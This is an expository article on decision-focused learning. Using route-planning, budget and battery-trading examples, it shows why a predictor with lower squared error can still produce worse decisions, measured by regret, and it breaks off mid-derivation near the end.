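# Why a predictor with lower squared error can still produce worse decisions

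## From a prediction to a decision: squared error and regret

Predict-then-optimise is a common way of making decisions under uncertainty. A statistical model first estimates unknown quantities, such as travel times, prices or demand. An optimisation program then picks the action that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. Engineers usually fit and compare the models by squared error, the squared distance between the estimates and the values later observed. The user's loss is the regret, which is the time or money lost by acting on the estimates instead of the true values. A perfect forecast has zero squared error and zero regret, but among imperfect forecasts, one with far larger squared error can lead to a better decision.

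### The two steps

Route planning is the usual example. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes a vehicle-routing problem that a company may solve several times a day. A model predicts the travel time on every road segment from traffic, weather and the time of day, and a solver then searches for the route with the shortest predicted travel time.

The features $x$ are whatever the planner can observe before the vehicle leaves. The unknown travel times form the cost vector $c$, with one entry per road segment. A predictor is a function $f$ that takes the features and outputs an estimate $\hat{c} = f(x)$ of that vector. A route is a list $w$ with a 1 for each segment the vehicle uses and a 0 for each segment it skips, so the total travel time is $c \cdot w$, the sum of the times on the segments in use. Most lists of ones and zeros are not routes, because the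 segments have to join up and lead from the start to the destination. The lists that do so make up the feasible set $S$. The second step returns

$$w^*(\hat{c}) = \arg\min_{w \in S} \hat{c} \cdot w,$$

the feasible route with the lowest predicted time.

Many problems besides route planning have the same form, such as matching workers to jobs, scheduling machines around energy prices, or choosing the most valuable projects that fit a limited budget. In the budget problem, the planner maximises value instead of minimising cost, so the signs flip. Two assumptions hold throughout: the total cost is linear in the unknown costs, and the planner knows the constraints in advance. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) found the second assumption in almost all the work it reviewed. Without it, a prediction error could produce a plan that nobody can carry out.

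### Two scores for one prediction

The squared error of a prediction adds up the squared mistakes over all the entries:

$$\|\hat{c} - c\|^2 = \sum_i (\hat{c}_i - c_i)^2.$$

Averaging the squared error over many cases gives the mean squared error (MSE). The formula does not include the feasible set, so a predictor has the same squared error whether a route planner uses its output or nobody does.

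Regret is the true cost of the decision taken on the prediction, minus the true cost of the best decision in hindsight:

$$\text{regret} = c \cdot w^*(\hat{c}) - c \cdot w^*(c).$$

Both terms use the true costs $c$, so the prediction affects regret only by determining which route is chosen. Regret is measured in minutes or pounds, and it cannot be negative because no route has a lower true cost than the best one. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial that shares its short title with the survey, points out that zero prediction error guarantees zero regret, but a prediction with errors can also have zero regret.

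When a prediction makes several routes tie for best, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate regret from the tied route that turns out worst. If they used the one that turns out best, a predictor that output zero for every road segment would make all routes tie and have zero regret every day, even though its predictions carried no information.

### The smallest reversal

Suppose the only decision is which of two parallel routes to take. Route 1 actually takes 10 minutes and route 2 takes 11, so $c = (10, 11)$.

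Predictor A outputs $(11, 10.5)$. It is off by 1 minute on route 1 and by half a minute on route 2, for a squared error of $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. Route 2 has the lower predicted time, so the driver takes it, spends 11 minutes driving, and has a regret of 1 minute.

Predictor B outputs $(20, 31)$, which is off by 10 and 20 minutes, for a squared error of $100 + 400 = 500$. But the driver takes route 1 because its predicted time is lower, and the regret is 0.

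B has 400 times the squared error of A but leads to the better decision. With two routes, the choice depends only on which predicted time is smaller. Route 2 is actually 1 minute slower than route 1. A predicts that route 2 is half a minute faster, so a driver who relies on A takes the slower route. B overstates the gap, predicting that route 2 is 11 minutes slower, but a driver who relies on it still takes the faster route.

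Predictions with equal squared error can also lead to different decisions. Mandi and colleagues give an example in which a buyer can take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. The predictions $(1.5, 3)$ and $(2.5, 2)$ both have a squared error of 1, but the first leads the buyer to the better item, and the second leads to the worse one and a loss of 0.5. The prediction $(0.5, 3)$ has a squared error of 4 and still leads the buyer to the better item.

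### The conditional mean

Travel times can differ between days with identical features, such as two wet Tuesdays at eight in the morning. Suppose route 1 always takes 10 minutes, while route 2 takes 8 minutes on half the days and 14 on the other half, and the planner can observe nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of day. The conditional mean, $\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]$, is the average of the unknown quantity $c$ (here, the travel times) given the observed features $x$. In this example it is $(10, 11)$, the same numbers as before, but now they are averages.

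The conditional mean is the prediction that minimises expected squared error. Shalizi (2024), in *Regression*, a textbook chapter, derives this in a few lines. For a single unknown cost $c$ with conditional mean $\mu$ and a guess $m$, write the error as $(c - \mu) + (\mu - m)$, square it and take the average. The cross term is $2(\mu - m)$ times the average of $c - \mu$, and that average is zero by the definition of $\mu$. What remains is

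$$\mathbb{E}[(c - m)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(c \mid x) + (\mu(x) - m)^2.$$

The guess appears only in the second term, which is zero when $m = \mu(x)$. On route 2, both possible times are 3 minutes from the mean, so the variance is 9. A guess of 11 minutes has an expected squared error of 9, even though it is wrong every day. A guess of 8 minutes is exactly right half the time but has an expected squared error of 18.

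Adding over all the entries of the cost vector and averaging over the features gives the same split for a whole predictor:

$$\text{MSE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\|c - \mu(x)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\mu(x) - f(x)\|^2.$$

The first part is noise that no predictor using these features can remove. The second is the predictor's squared distance from the conditional mean.

The conditional mean also determines the best decision, because travel time is linear in $c$. For any fixed route $w$, the expected travel time given the features is $\mathbb{E}[c \cdot w \mid x] = \mu(x) \cdot w$, which doesn't depend on the spread, shape or any other property of the distribution. A planner who knew $\mu(x)$ could take $w^*(\mu(x))$ and do as well, on average, as the features allow.

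### Regret that nobody can avoid

Even the best decisions the features allow leave some regret. A driver who knows that the averages are 10 and 11 takes route 1 every day. On days when route 2 would have taken 8 minutes, the driver loses 2 minutes, and on other days the driver loses nothing. The average regret is 1 minute, and better prediction from the same features cannot lower it. Decision theorists call this amount the expected value of perfect information, which is the average time the driver would save if told each morning which kind of day it was.

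Excess regret is whatever comes on top of that. In the two-route example the numbers are these:

| Prediction for the two routes | MSE | Route taken | Average regret | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean (10, 11) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor A (11, 10.5) | 10.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictor B (20, 31) | 509 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A's driver takes route 2, losing nothing on the 8-minute days and 4 minutes on the 14-minute days, for an average loss of 2 minutes. Of that, 1 minute was unavoidable. Each MSE in the table also includes an unavoidable part, 9 for noise, added to the earlier squared error of 1.25 for A or 500 for the other predictor. Noise makes up most of A's MSE, so by this measure A looks almost as good as the best possible predictor.

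Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, state the separation in general. Let $R(f)$ be the average regret of a predictor and $R^*$ the lowest average regret that any decision rule based on the features can reach. Then

$$R(f) - R^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(x) \cdot w^*(f(x)) - \mu(x) \cdot w^*(\mu(x))\big].$$

The hindsight cost $c \cdot w^*(c)$ is the same for every predictor, so it cancels in the difference. The features determine the route, so averaging over the remaining uncertainty in the costs replaces $c$ with $\mu(x)$. Excess regret is therefore ordinary regret with the conditional mean in place of the true costs. For A, this gives $11 - 10 = 1$, as in the table.

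Papers use the word "regret" for different quantities. Liu calls the full quantity "decision loss." Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, use "regret" for the excess alone. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026) uses it for the unavoidable remainder, in a setting without features. A result about one of these quantities can look false to a reader who has another in mind.

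### Two different claims

People who say that a more accurate predictor does not always lead to better decisions may mean either of two things, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

The example of A and B proves that, of two finished predictors, the one with the lower MSE can have the higher regret. This also happens outside toy examples. *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) reports experiments on simulated and real data in which the model with the best decisions sometimes had double the prediction error of the most accurate model.

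Forecasters know a more general version of this problem. Squared error belongs to a family of scoring functions, the Bregman functions, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies these as exactly the scores for which the mean is an optimal forecast. Each of them comes from a convex function $\varphi$ by the recipe

$$\varphi(c) - \varphi(\hat{c}) - \nabla\varphi(\hat{c}) \cdot (c - \hat{c}).$$

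With $\varphi(c) = \|c\|^2$, the recipe gives squared error. With $\varphi(c) = -\min_{w \in S} c \cdot w$, minus the best attainable cost, it gives regret. The slope of this $\varphi$ at $\hat{c}$ is $-w^*(\hat{c})$, so the terms in $\hat{c}$ cancel, leaving $c \cdot w^*(\hat{c}) - c \cdot w^*(c)$. Squared error and regret therefore have the same ideal forecast but rank other forecasts differently.

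Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows how easily such rankings flip. Two Bregman functions are sure to agree on which of two forecasters is better if one forecaster has all the information of the other, both use correct models, and neither has any estimation error. If any of those conditions fails, the order can depend on the score. Patton's own case is US inflation, where a survey of professional forecasters beats a survey of consumers on squared error and loses to it on Bregman functions that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. (Regret sits at the edge of the class Patton studies, since he requires $\varphi$ to be strictly convex and the $\varphi$ for regret is made of flat pieces. Those pieces are why a prediction as wild as B's can tie with the conditional mean.)

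The other, stronger claim is that training a predictor on squared error can miss the best available decision rule. The two-route example does not establish this, because a modeller who minimises squared error there, with enough data and a flexible enough model, ends up at $(10, 11)$ and sends the driver down route 1. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove more generally that the conditional mean minimises expected regret as well as expected squared error, as long as one decision is uniquely best under that mean. They add that this holds only with full information and a well-specified model class, one that contains the true relationship between features and costs.

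Suppose instead that A and B are the only predictors available. Choosing the one with lower squared error means choosing A, 10.25 against 509, and the driver loses a minute a day that B would have saved. Practical model classes have more than two members, but the same thing can happen whenever the class is misspecified, meaning that no member matches the truth. Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with 20 data points and two roads whose travel times curve with a single feature, using a straight line to predict each time. The least-squares lines follow the data closely, but they cross far from the point where the faster road changes, and the driver takes the wrong road for every feature value in between. The lines they obtained by minimising regret directly, which is called decision-focused training, fit the data poorly but have zero regret on it.

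Squared error is the wrong loss to train on only under some conditions, although that picture has persuaded many people that it is wrong in general. Hu and colleagues show that when the model class contains the truth, decisions based on least squares can approach the best possible ones faster, as data accumulate, than decisions from a model trained directly to minimize the loss from its decisions. Most of the disagreement is over how often squared error is the wrong choice.

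Several separate mechanisms explain the two claims. Some prediction errors cannot change the choice because the estimate stays on the same side of every decision boundary (the cost vectors at which two decisions tie for best), but they still count in full towards squared error. Other errors do change the choice, and the harm they do depends on how nearly the options were tied, how much is at stake between them, and the direction of the error. A model too simple to fit well everywhere must be wrong somewhere, and least squares distributes its errors without regard to where they would change the decision. When cost is not linear in the unknown quantity, even a perfect estimate of the average can lead to the wrong action. An optimiser that searches a very large set of options also tends to choose those whose value the predictor overestimates, so errors too rare to show in the MSE can determine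 the choice.

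## Prediction errors that cannot change the choice

Suppose every route to a town crosses one bridge, and after the bridge a driver can take road A or road B. The bridge takes 20 minutes, road A takes 10 and road B takes 12. One predictor outputs $(50, 10, 12)$. Its estimate for the bridge is 30 minutes too high, so its squared error is 900. But this error adds the same 30 minutes to both routes, so the driver still takes road A and has no regret. A second predictor outputs $(20, 11.5, 11)$. Its squared error is only $2.25 + 1 = 3.25$, but its predicted time is lower for road B, so the driver takes road B and loses 2 minutes.

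The error on the bridge adds 30 minutes to the predicted time of both routes, so it cannot change which route has the lower predicted time. Equal errors on roads A and B would also cancel.

### Common errors and differences

For two options, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors, predicted cost minus true cost. Their squared error splits into two parts:

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 + e_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(e_1 - e_2)^2.$$

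The first part is the common error, and the second is the error in the difference between the options. The choice depends on the predicted gap,

$$\hat{c}_2 - \hat{c}_1 = (c_2 - c_1) - (e_1 - e_2),$$

and the sum $e_1 + e_2$ does not appear in it. If option 1 is really better by a gap $g$, the choice flips only when $e_1 - e_2$ is larger than $g$.

The two predictors from the previous section, for routes that really take 10 and 11 minutes, split like this:

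| | Errors | Common part | Difference part | $e_1 - e_2$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | (1, −0.5) | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Predictor B | (10, 20) | 450 | 50 | −10 | 0 |

Nine tenths of predictor B's squared error is common to both routes, so it cannot change which route is chosen. This is only part of the explanation, because the remaining 50 is still about 44 times predictor A's 1.125. The sign of the error also matters, since only predictor A's error shifts the predicted gap between the routes in the direction opposite to the true gap.

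The smallest squared error that can produce a tie is $g^2/2$, which occurs when the predictions for the two options are each off by half the gap $g$, toward the other. Roads A and B differ by 2 minutes, so the threshold is 2, and the prediction $(20, 11, 11)$ reaches it. If the squared error is below 2, the driver takes road A. Above 2, the squared error alone does not determine the choice.

### One cone for each decision

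With more than two options, each feasible decision $w$ has its own set of cost vectors for which it is best:

$$N(w) = \{c : c \cdot w \le c \cdot w' \text{ for every } w' \in S\}.$$

This set is the normal cone of $w$. Each inequality divides the space of cost vectors along a flat boundary through the origin, where $w$ and $w'$ have equal cost. For two parallel routes, the space is a plane, and the two cones are the halves on either side of the diagonal.

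Larger problems have many more cones. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, use a standard test problem in which a driver crosses a 5-by-5 grid of intersections from one corner to the opposite one, moving only right or down. There are 70 such routes, and so 70 cones. Guyard, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Decision Tree Policies for Integer Linear Programs*, point out that the number generally grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They also observe that solving the problem for a given cost vector amounts to finding the cone that contains that vector.

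A prediction affects regret only through the decision, so regret is the same for all predictions inside a cone, however far apart they are. This gives regret several properties that squared error lacks.

Multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number doesn't change regret, because the prediction stays in the same cone. If the true times are $(10, 11)$, for example, a prediction of $(20, 22)$ has a squared error of 221 and no regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas compare this with sorting cases into two classes by the sign of a score, where the size of the score is irrelevant, and prove that the usual count of classification mistakes is a special case of regret. The scaling has to apply to every option, though. If there were also a train known to take 15 minutes, a driver relying on the prediction $(20, 22)$ would take the train and lose 5 minutes.

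Regret jumps when a prediction crosses the boundary between two decisions. Suppose a predictor is exactly right about the 10-minute route, and its estimate for the 11-minute route falls from 10.01 to 9.99. The squared error rises from 0.98 to 1.02, and the regret rises from 0 to 1 minute. The jump equals the difference in true travel time between the two routes and does not depend on how far the prediction moved.

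Regret is also asymmetric, as Liu notes. With true times $(10, 11)$ and predicted times $(11, 10.5)$, the driver takes route 2 and loses 1 minute. If we swap the true and predicted times, the driver takes route 1 and loses only half a minute. The squared error is 1.25 in both cases.

Whether an error can change the choice also depends on its direction. Mandi and colleagues point out that when a buyer selects items by predicted value, overestimating the items in the best selection or underestimating the others does no harm. The reverse is true for a planner choosing the fastest route. The planner can underestimate the time for any segment on the best route and overestimate it for any segment off that route, by any amount, and the route will still have the lowest predicted time. The underestimates lower its predicted time at least as much as any other route's, because another route is affected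 only through the segments it shares.

### Directions in which every decision costs the same

The bridge is the simplest case of an error that adds the same amount to every feasible decision. Other cases are harder to spot. Suppose a manager assigns ten workers to ten jobs, one each. If the predictions overestimate one worker's time by an hour on every job, the predicted total time rises by an hour for every possible assignment. The same happens if they overestimate the time for one job by an hour for every worker.

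*Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a decision $w$ must satisfy $Aw = b$ and have no negative entries, any two feasible decisions differ by some $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$. The part of the cost vector perpendicular to all these differences adds the same amount to the total cost of every feasible decision, so it cannot affect the choice. The costs of options that no feasible decision uses cannot affect it either.

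We can use the rule to count the harmless directions in the grid problem, which has 40 road segments. Suppose we add a minute to every segment leaving an intersection and subtract a minute from every segment entering it. A route that passes through uses one of each, so its total does not change. At the start or the destination, the adjustment changes every route's total equally. There are 25 such adjustments, one for each intersection, but making all of them at once cancels out on every segment, so only 24 are independent. The remaining 16 directions can affect the choice. There is one for each block of the grid, and it changes the difference in travel time between the two ways round the block. If the errors on the 40 segments were independent and equally large on average, 60% of the expected squared error would lie in directions that cannot change the choice of route.

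The feasible set determines which errors are harmless. Overestimating every segment by a minute is harmless in this grid because every route has eight segments. On an ordinary road map, it would favour routes with fewer segments. Lee and colleagues changed the feasible set after training by training predictors on routes between one pair of opposite corners and testing them on routes between the other pair, with costs generated in the same way. In the hardest version of the task, the least-squares predictor's regret was about 15% of the best possible cost on the original routes and 14% on the new ones. Regret rose from 4% to 43% for a predictor trained with SPO+, Elmachtoub and Grigas's more tractable substitute for regret. Lee and colleagues suggest that predictors trained this way had learned which paths were good instead of learning costs that carry over to other routes.

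Prior knowledge about costs can further reduce the directions in which a prediction error could change the choice. Bennouna and colleagues describe a city that wants the cheapest route for a new subway line and can pay for engineering studies of particular stretches. If both ends of the line are in the north, the costs of stretches far to the south are unlikely to affect which route is cheapest. The city needs only enough measurements to identify the cheapest route under any costs it considers plausible. They prove that a set of measurements is sufficient exactly when, together with what the city already knows, it covers every cost direction that could change the best route.

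Prediction errors in some directions are also harmless when the decision changes smoothly with the prediction instead of jumping. Lee and colleagues study problems whose cost includes a known, strictly convex term, such as an investor's penalty for risk. They prove that, as long as the same constraints remain binding, the gradient of regret with respect to the prediction is $P(\hat{c} - c)$. The matrix $P$ rescales the error by the curvature of the convex term, then removes the part perpendicular to every direction in which the decision can move.

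The simplest example is an investor who divides a fixed sum among $n$ assets, with a penalty of $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared holdings. If no other constraint binds, regret works out as

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - \bar{e})^2,$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the average error. This is squared error with the common part removed, up to a constant factor. Overestimating every return by two percentage points costs the investor nothing. But doubling every predicted return does do harm here, because the investor puts too much money into the assets that look best. Scale invariance does not carry over from the linear case.

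### The distance to the nearest boundary

How large an error has to be before it can change the choice depends on how close the cost vector is to a boundary. If $w^*$ is the only best decision under $\hat{c}$, Liu gives the distance as

$$d(\hat{c}) = \min_{w \ne w^*} \frac{\hat{c} \cdot (w - w^*)}{\|w - w^*\|}.$$

The minimum is over the corner points of the feasible set, which are the individual routes in a route problem. The numerator is the gap in predicted cost between an alternative and the best decision. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) explains that the denominator converts that gap into a distance between cost vectors.

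The second-best option does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the best route has ten segments and a predicted time of 30 minutes. One alternative takes 32 minutes and replaces a single segment with another. The two routes differ in two entries, so the distance to that boundary is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Another alternative takes 33 minutes and shares no segments with the best route, so the distance to its boundary is $3/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.67$. Errors of 0.15 minutes on each of the 20 segments can close the 3-minute gap if they all point the wrong way, and their total squared error is 0.45. Closing the 2-minute gap with equal errors on two segments requires an error of 1 minute on each, for a total squared error of 2.

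The formula also applies at the true costs $c$. If the distance between the prediction and $c$ is less than $d(c)$, regret is zero. *PolyStepOR* (2026) proves that this radius is exact: the best decision cannot change inside it, and at the radius itself some change in the costs produces a tie, so the choice depends on how the solver breaks ties. Outside the radius, whether the decision changes depends on the direction of the error. Even if it does change, the new decision may have the same true cost as the old one.

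Liu applies the distance to data collection. Suppose an analyst is confident that the conditional mean lies within some radius of the current prediction. If that radius is smaller than $d(\hat{c})$, every plausible cost vector leads to the same decision. Collecting more data for those features could still lower the squared error, but it could not improve the choice.

### Decisions that use only order or membership

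Some decisions depend on even less of the prediction. In top-$k$ selection, a planner picks the $k$ items with the highest predicted values, so errors that leave the same $k$ items on top don't change the choice. Suppose five projects are worth 9, 8, 5, 4 and 1, and the planner can fund two. The prediction $(6, 7, 5, 1, 4)$ has a squared error of 28 and puts the best two projects in the wrong order, but the planner still funds both. The prediction $(9, 6, 6.5, 4, 1)$ has a squared error of 6.25, but the planner funds the third project instead of the second, losing 3 in value.

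In a ranking problem the whole order matters. Suppose a clerk handles jobs one at a time and wants to minimise the sum of their completion times. With $n$ jobs, the duration of the first counts $n$ times because every job waits for it, the second counts $n - 1$ times, and so on. The total is linear in the durations, and the best schedule runs the jobs from shortest to longest. The clerk therefore needs only the order of the durations. Squaring every predicted duration would not change the schedule, even though it distorts the predictions far more than a change of scale does.

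When a decision's cost is the sum of several individual costs, predicting the order of those costs correctly does not guarantee the best choice. Suppose one route has two segments of 3 minutes each, and another has segments of 1 and 4 minutes. If the predictor outputs 6 for the 4-minute segment and is right about the rest, the segments stay in the correct order, but the predicted totals are 6 and 7 minutes, so the driver takes the slower route. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning: Through the Lens of Learning to Rank*, therefore rank whole decisions instead of their components. Regret is zero as long as the prediction ranks the best feasible decision first, even if it puts the others in the wrong order.

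A battery operator charges when electricity is cheap and sells when it is expensive, so the schedule depends mainly on which hours have the lowest and highest prices. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) argues that a forecast can be close to the realised prices on average and still rank the hours wrongly. It proposes using a rank correlation, which measures how many pairs of hours are in the right order. This is closer to what the operator needs, although it also counts mistakes in ordering two mid-priced hours when the battery would be idle.

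The level of prices matters again once trading has a cost. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), the simulated operator picks the pair of hours with the best predicted spread but trades only if the expected profit exceeds €50. A forecast that halves every price leads to the same pair of hours, but the operator may skip a profitable trade. Energy losses have a similar effect, since an equal error in every hour's price changes the predicted profit when a battery sells less energy than it buys.

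### Making one error larger

Large errors can be harmless and small ones costly, but that doesn't mean regret is unrelated to the size of the error. Liu proves that if an error grows along one fixed direction, regret never falls. Take true costs $c$, a direction $\Delta$, and predictions $c + t\Delta$ for $t \ge 0$. Choose two sizes $s < t$, and let $w_s$ and $w_t$ be the best decisions under the two predictions. Each is at least as good as the other under its own prediction:

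$$(c + s\Delta) \cdot w_s \le (c + s\Delta) \cdot w_t, \qquad (c + t\Delta) \cdot w_t \le (c + t\Delta) \cdot w_s.$$

Let $A = c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ be the difference in true cost and $B = \Delta \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ the difference along the error. The inequalities become $A + sB \ge 0$ and $A + tB \le 0$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $(t - s)B \le 0$, so $B \le 0$. Then $A \ge -sB \ge 0$, so the decision under the larger error costs at least as much as the one under the smaller error.

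The reason is that the solver minimises a sum of the true cost and $t$ times an irrelevant cost. As $t$ grows, the irrelevant cost has more weight, and the solver accepts a higher true cost to reduce it. Suppose three routes take 10, 11 and 15 minutes, and the error adds $t$ minutes to the first and takes $t$ off the third:

| Size of the error, $t$ | Squared error, $2t^2$ | Route taken | Regret |
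|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | below 2 | 1 | 0 |
| between 1 and 4 | 2 to 32 | 2 | 1 |
| above 4 | above 32 | 3 | 5 |

Regret rises in steps and then stays at 5, while squared error keeps growing. Of any two of these predictions, the one with lower squared error never has higher regret, though their regret may be equal. The same is true of excess regret when the conditional mean replaces $c$.

A reversal, in which the prediction with the lower squared error has the higher regret, therefore requires two errors that point in different directions. An example from Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues shows how much direction can matter. A decision-maker can take either, both or neither of two items with true costs of 2 and −5, so the best choice is the second item alone. The predictions $(-1, 1)$ and $(5, -11)$ both have a squared error of 45. With $(-1, 1)$, the decision-maker takes only the first item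 and has a regret of 7. With $(5, -11)$, the decision-maker chooses correctly. The errors, $(-3, 6)$ and $(3, -6)$, differ only in sign, and squaring removes the sign. Scoring the predicted differences in cost between decisions doesn't help if the score still squares the errors. For both predictions, the squared errors in the differences between the best decision and each of the other three add up to $9 + 36 + 81 = 126$.

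Moving every prediction halfway towards the conditional mean cannot raise excess regret in any single case, so it cannot raise the average. But a new model with a lower MSE usually corrects some errors and introduces others. In the bridge example, switching from the first predictor to the second removes a 30-minute error that had no effect on the route and adds two errors, of 1.5 minutes and 1 minute, that together make the driver take the wrong road.

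## What an error costs on average: close calls, stakes and direction

A planner uses the same predictor in many cases, so the relevant measure is the average regret across them. Squared error weights every case equally, while average regret depends on how often errors change the planner's choice and how much worse each wrong choice is than the best one.

An example with one unknown number shows the difference. Suppose a cost coefficient $X$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A planner sees a prediction of $X$ and picks a number $w$ between −1 and 1 to minimize the cost $Xw$. The best choice is $w = -1$ when $X$ is positive and $w = 1$ when $X$ is negative, so the only boundary between the two choices is at $X = 0$. Picking the wrong endpoint gives a cost of $|X|$ instead of $-|X|$, so the regret is $2|X|$.

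One predictor outputs $X - 0.1$. It is 0.1 too low every time, so its MSE is 0.01. The planner chooses wrongly only when $X$ lies between 0 and 0.1, which happens in 5% of cases. The average regret in those cases is 0.1, so the average over all cases is 0.005.

Another predictor is exact except when $X$ is within 0.1 of zero, where it gets the sign wrong and outputs $-X$. Its error in those cases is $2X$, and its MSE is

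$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-0.1}^{0.1} 4x^2\,dx = 0.00133.$$

The planner now chooses wrongly in 10% of cases. The average regret in those cases is again 0.1, so the average over all cases is 0.01. The MSE is 7.5 times lower than with the constant shift, but the regret is twice as high.

| Prediction | MSE | Wrong choices | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X - 0.1$ | 0.01 | 5% | 0.005 |
| $X$, with the sign flipped within 0.1 of zero | 0.00133 | 10% | 0.01 |
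| $X$, with the sign flipped within 0.05 of −1 or 1 | 0.190 | 5% | 0.0975 |
| $2X$ | 0.333 | 0% | 0 |

The number of wrong choices doesn't determine the regret either. Flipping the sign near −1 and 1 produces as many wrong choices as the constant shift, but 19.5 times the regret, because the stakes are highest at the ends of the range.

Flipping the sign in a narrower range around zero widens the gap between the two scores. If the range is $|X| < \delta$, the MSE is $4\delta^3/3$ and the regret is $\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a constant shift with the same regret has 150 times the MSE. This happens because a small error can reverse the choice when the options are nearly tied, and squaring a small error makes it even smaller.

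### How regret grows with the size of the error

Errors that flip the sign exactly around the boundary are contrived. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues analyze errors that vary smoothly from case to case. They write the prediction as $\mu + \varepsilon h(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the conditional mean, $h$ is a fixed pattern of errors and $\varepsilon$ is their size, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink.

Regret jumps in any single case, but its average over cases does not. For small errors, that average is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. An error of size $\varepsilon$ can change the choice only in cases within a distance of order $\varepsilon$ from a boundary, and the share of such cases is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The options in those cases are nearly tied, so the regret from a wrong choice is also proportional to $\varepsilon$. For the constant shift in the example, the share of wrong choices is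 $\varepsilon/2$ and their average regret is $\varepsilon$, so the average regret over all cases is $\varepsilon^2/2$.

*Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) proves a related bound for a learner that makes a long series of choices. If the features follow a normal distribution and the learner's flat decision boundary is tilted slightly away from the correct one, the expected loss is at most a constant times the square of the tilt.

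The full formula of Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues is

$$R(f) - R^* \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_W \int_W p(q)\,\|d_W\|\,\big(n_W \cdot h(q)\big)^2\,dq.$$

The sum runs over the boundaries $W$ between neighbouring decisions, and each integral runs over the cost vectors $q$ on that boundary. The density $p(q)$ measures how many cases lie at the boundary. The vector $d_W$ is the difference between the two decisions, and its length determines how fast the cost of a wrong choice grows as a case moves away from the tie. The vector $n_W$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary, so $n_W \cdot h(q)$ is the part of the error that moves the prediction towards or away from the other side.

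With two parallel routes and errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ in their predicted times, the formula reduces to

$$R(f) - R^* \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,(e_1 - e_2)^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of days on which the expected times are equal. Suppose the expected gap between the routes is spread evenly from −20 to 20 minutes, so $\rho$ is 1/40 per minute, and the predictor misjudges the gap by 2 minutes. The average excess regret is 0.05 minutes. If the gap ranges only from −5 to 5 minutes, close calls are four times as common, and the same error costs 0.2 minutes. If the planner sends ten vehicles down the chosen route, the cost is ten times higher. None of these changes affects the squared error.

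The law also applies to random errors if we replace $(n_W \cdot h)^2$ with its average. A predictor whose error in the gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, also has an excess regret of about 0.05 minutes. Random errors do not cancel out, because an error in either direction can only add regret.

Regret and MSE both scale with $\varepsilon^2$ only while the pattern of errors stays the same. A new model usually has a new pattern, so regret is not proportional to MSE in general. The proof also assumes that the density and the errors change gradually from one cost vector to the next. The sign-flipping predictor violates this assumption as $\delta$ shrinks, because its errors become more concentrated at the boundary. Its regret can therefore fall with $\delta^2$ while its MSE falls with $\delta^3$.

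To test the law, Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues took three feasible sets (a triangle, a pentagon and a cube), sampled two million cost vectors, and shifted each one by the same error. They repeated this with errors $\varepsilon$ from 1/2 down to 1/512. If regret is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, plotting it against $\varepsilon$ on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope 2. The measured slopes were between 1.980 and 2.016. The fit was worse for large errors, as expected, because the law describes small ones. The test confirms the formula for errors that the researchers designed, but it does not show how the errors of trained predictors are distributed around boundaries.

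### Spending effort where it affects the decision

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also used the formula to divide a computing budget. In their experiment, a battery operator uses Californian electricity prices to plan 24 hours of charging and selling. A model simulates possible prices, and the operator acts on the average of the simulations. More simulations make the average less noisy, but the operator can run only 480 across all the planning problems.

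The simulated prices have one of two kinds of noise. One kind moves every hour's price up or down together by about \$1.88 per megawatt-hour. The other raises evening prices by about \$3.04 and lowers early-morning prices by about \$2.53, or does the reverse. Both have the same total variance, so removing either would lower squared error by the same amount. But a battery earns money from price differences between hours, which the first kind doesn't change.

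Let $a_i$ be the part of the noise variance in problem $i$ that can affect the decision. The regret it causes after $M_i$ simulations is proportional to $a_i/M_i$. The best way to divide a fixed budget of simulations is to make $M_i$ proportional to $\sqrt{a_i}$, so a problem with nine times the relevant variance gets three times the simulations. This rule assigned most of the budget to the problems with evening-and-morning noise. Over 500 runs, the average regret was 30.8% lower than with an equal split. The gain could be much smaller where the kinds of noise differ less in their relevance to the decision than these two did for a battery.

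### When the decision moves gradually

When the cost includes a known, strictly convex term, the decision shifts gradually with the prediction instead of jumping. Suppose a planner chooses $z = (z_1, z_2)$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2 + c \cdot z \quad \text{with} \quad z_1 + z_2 = 1,$$

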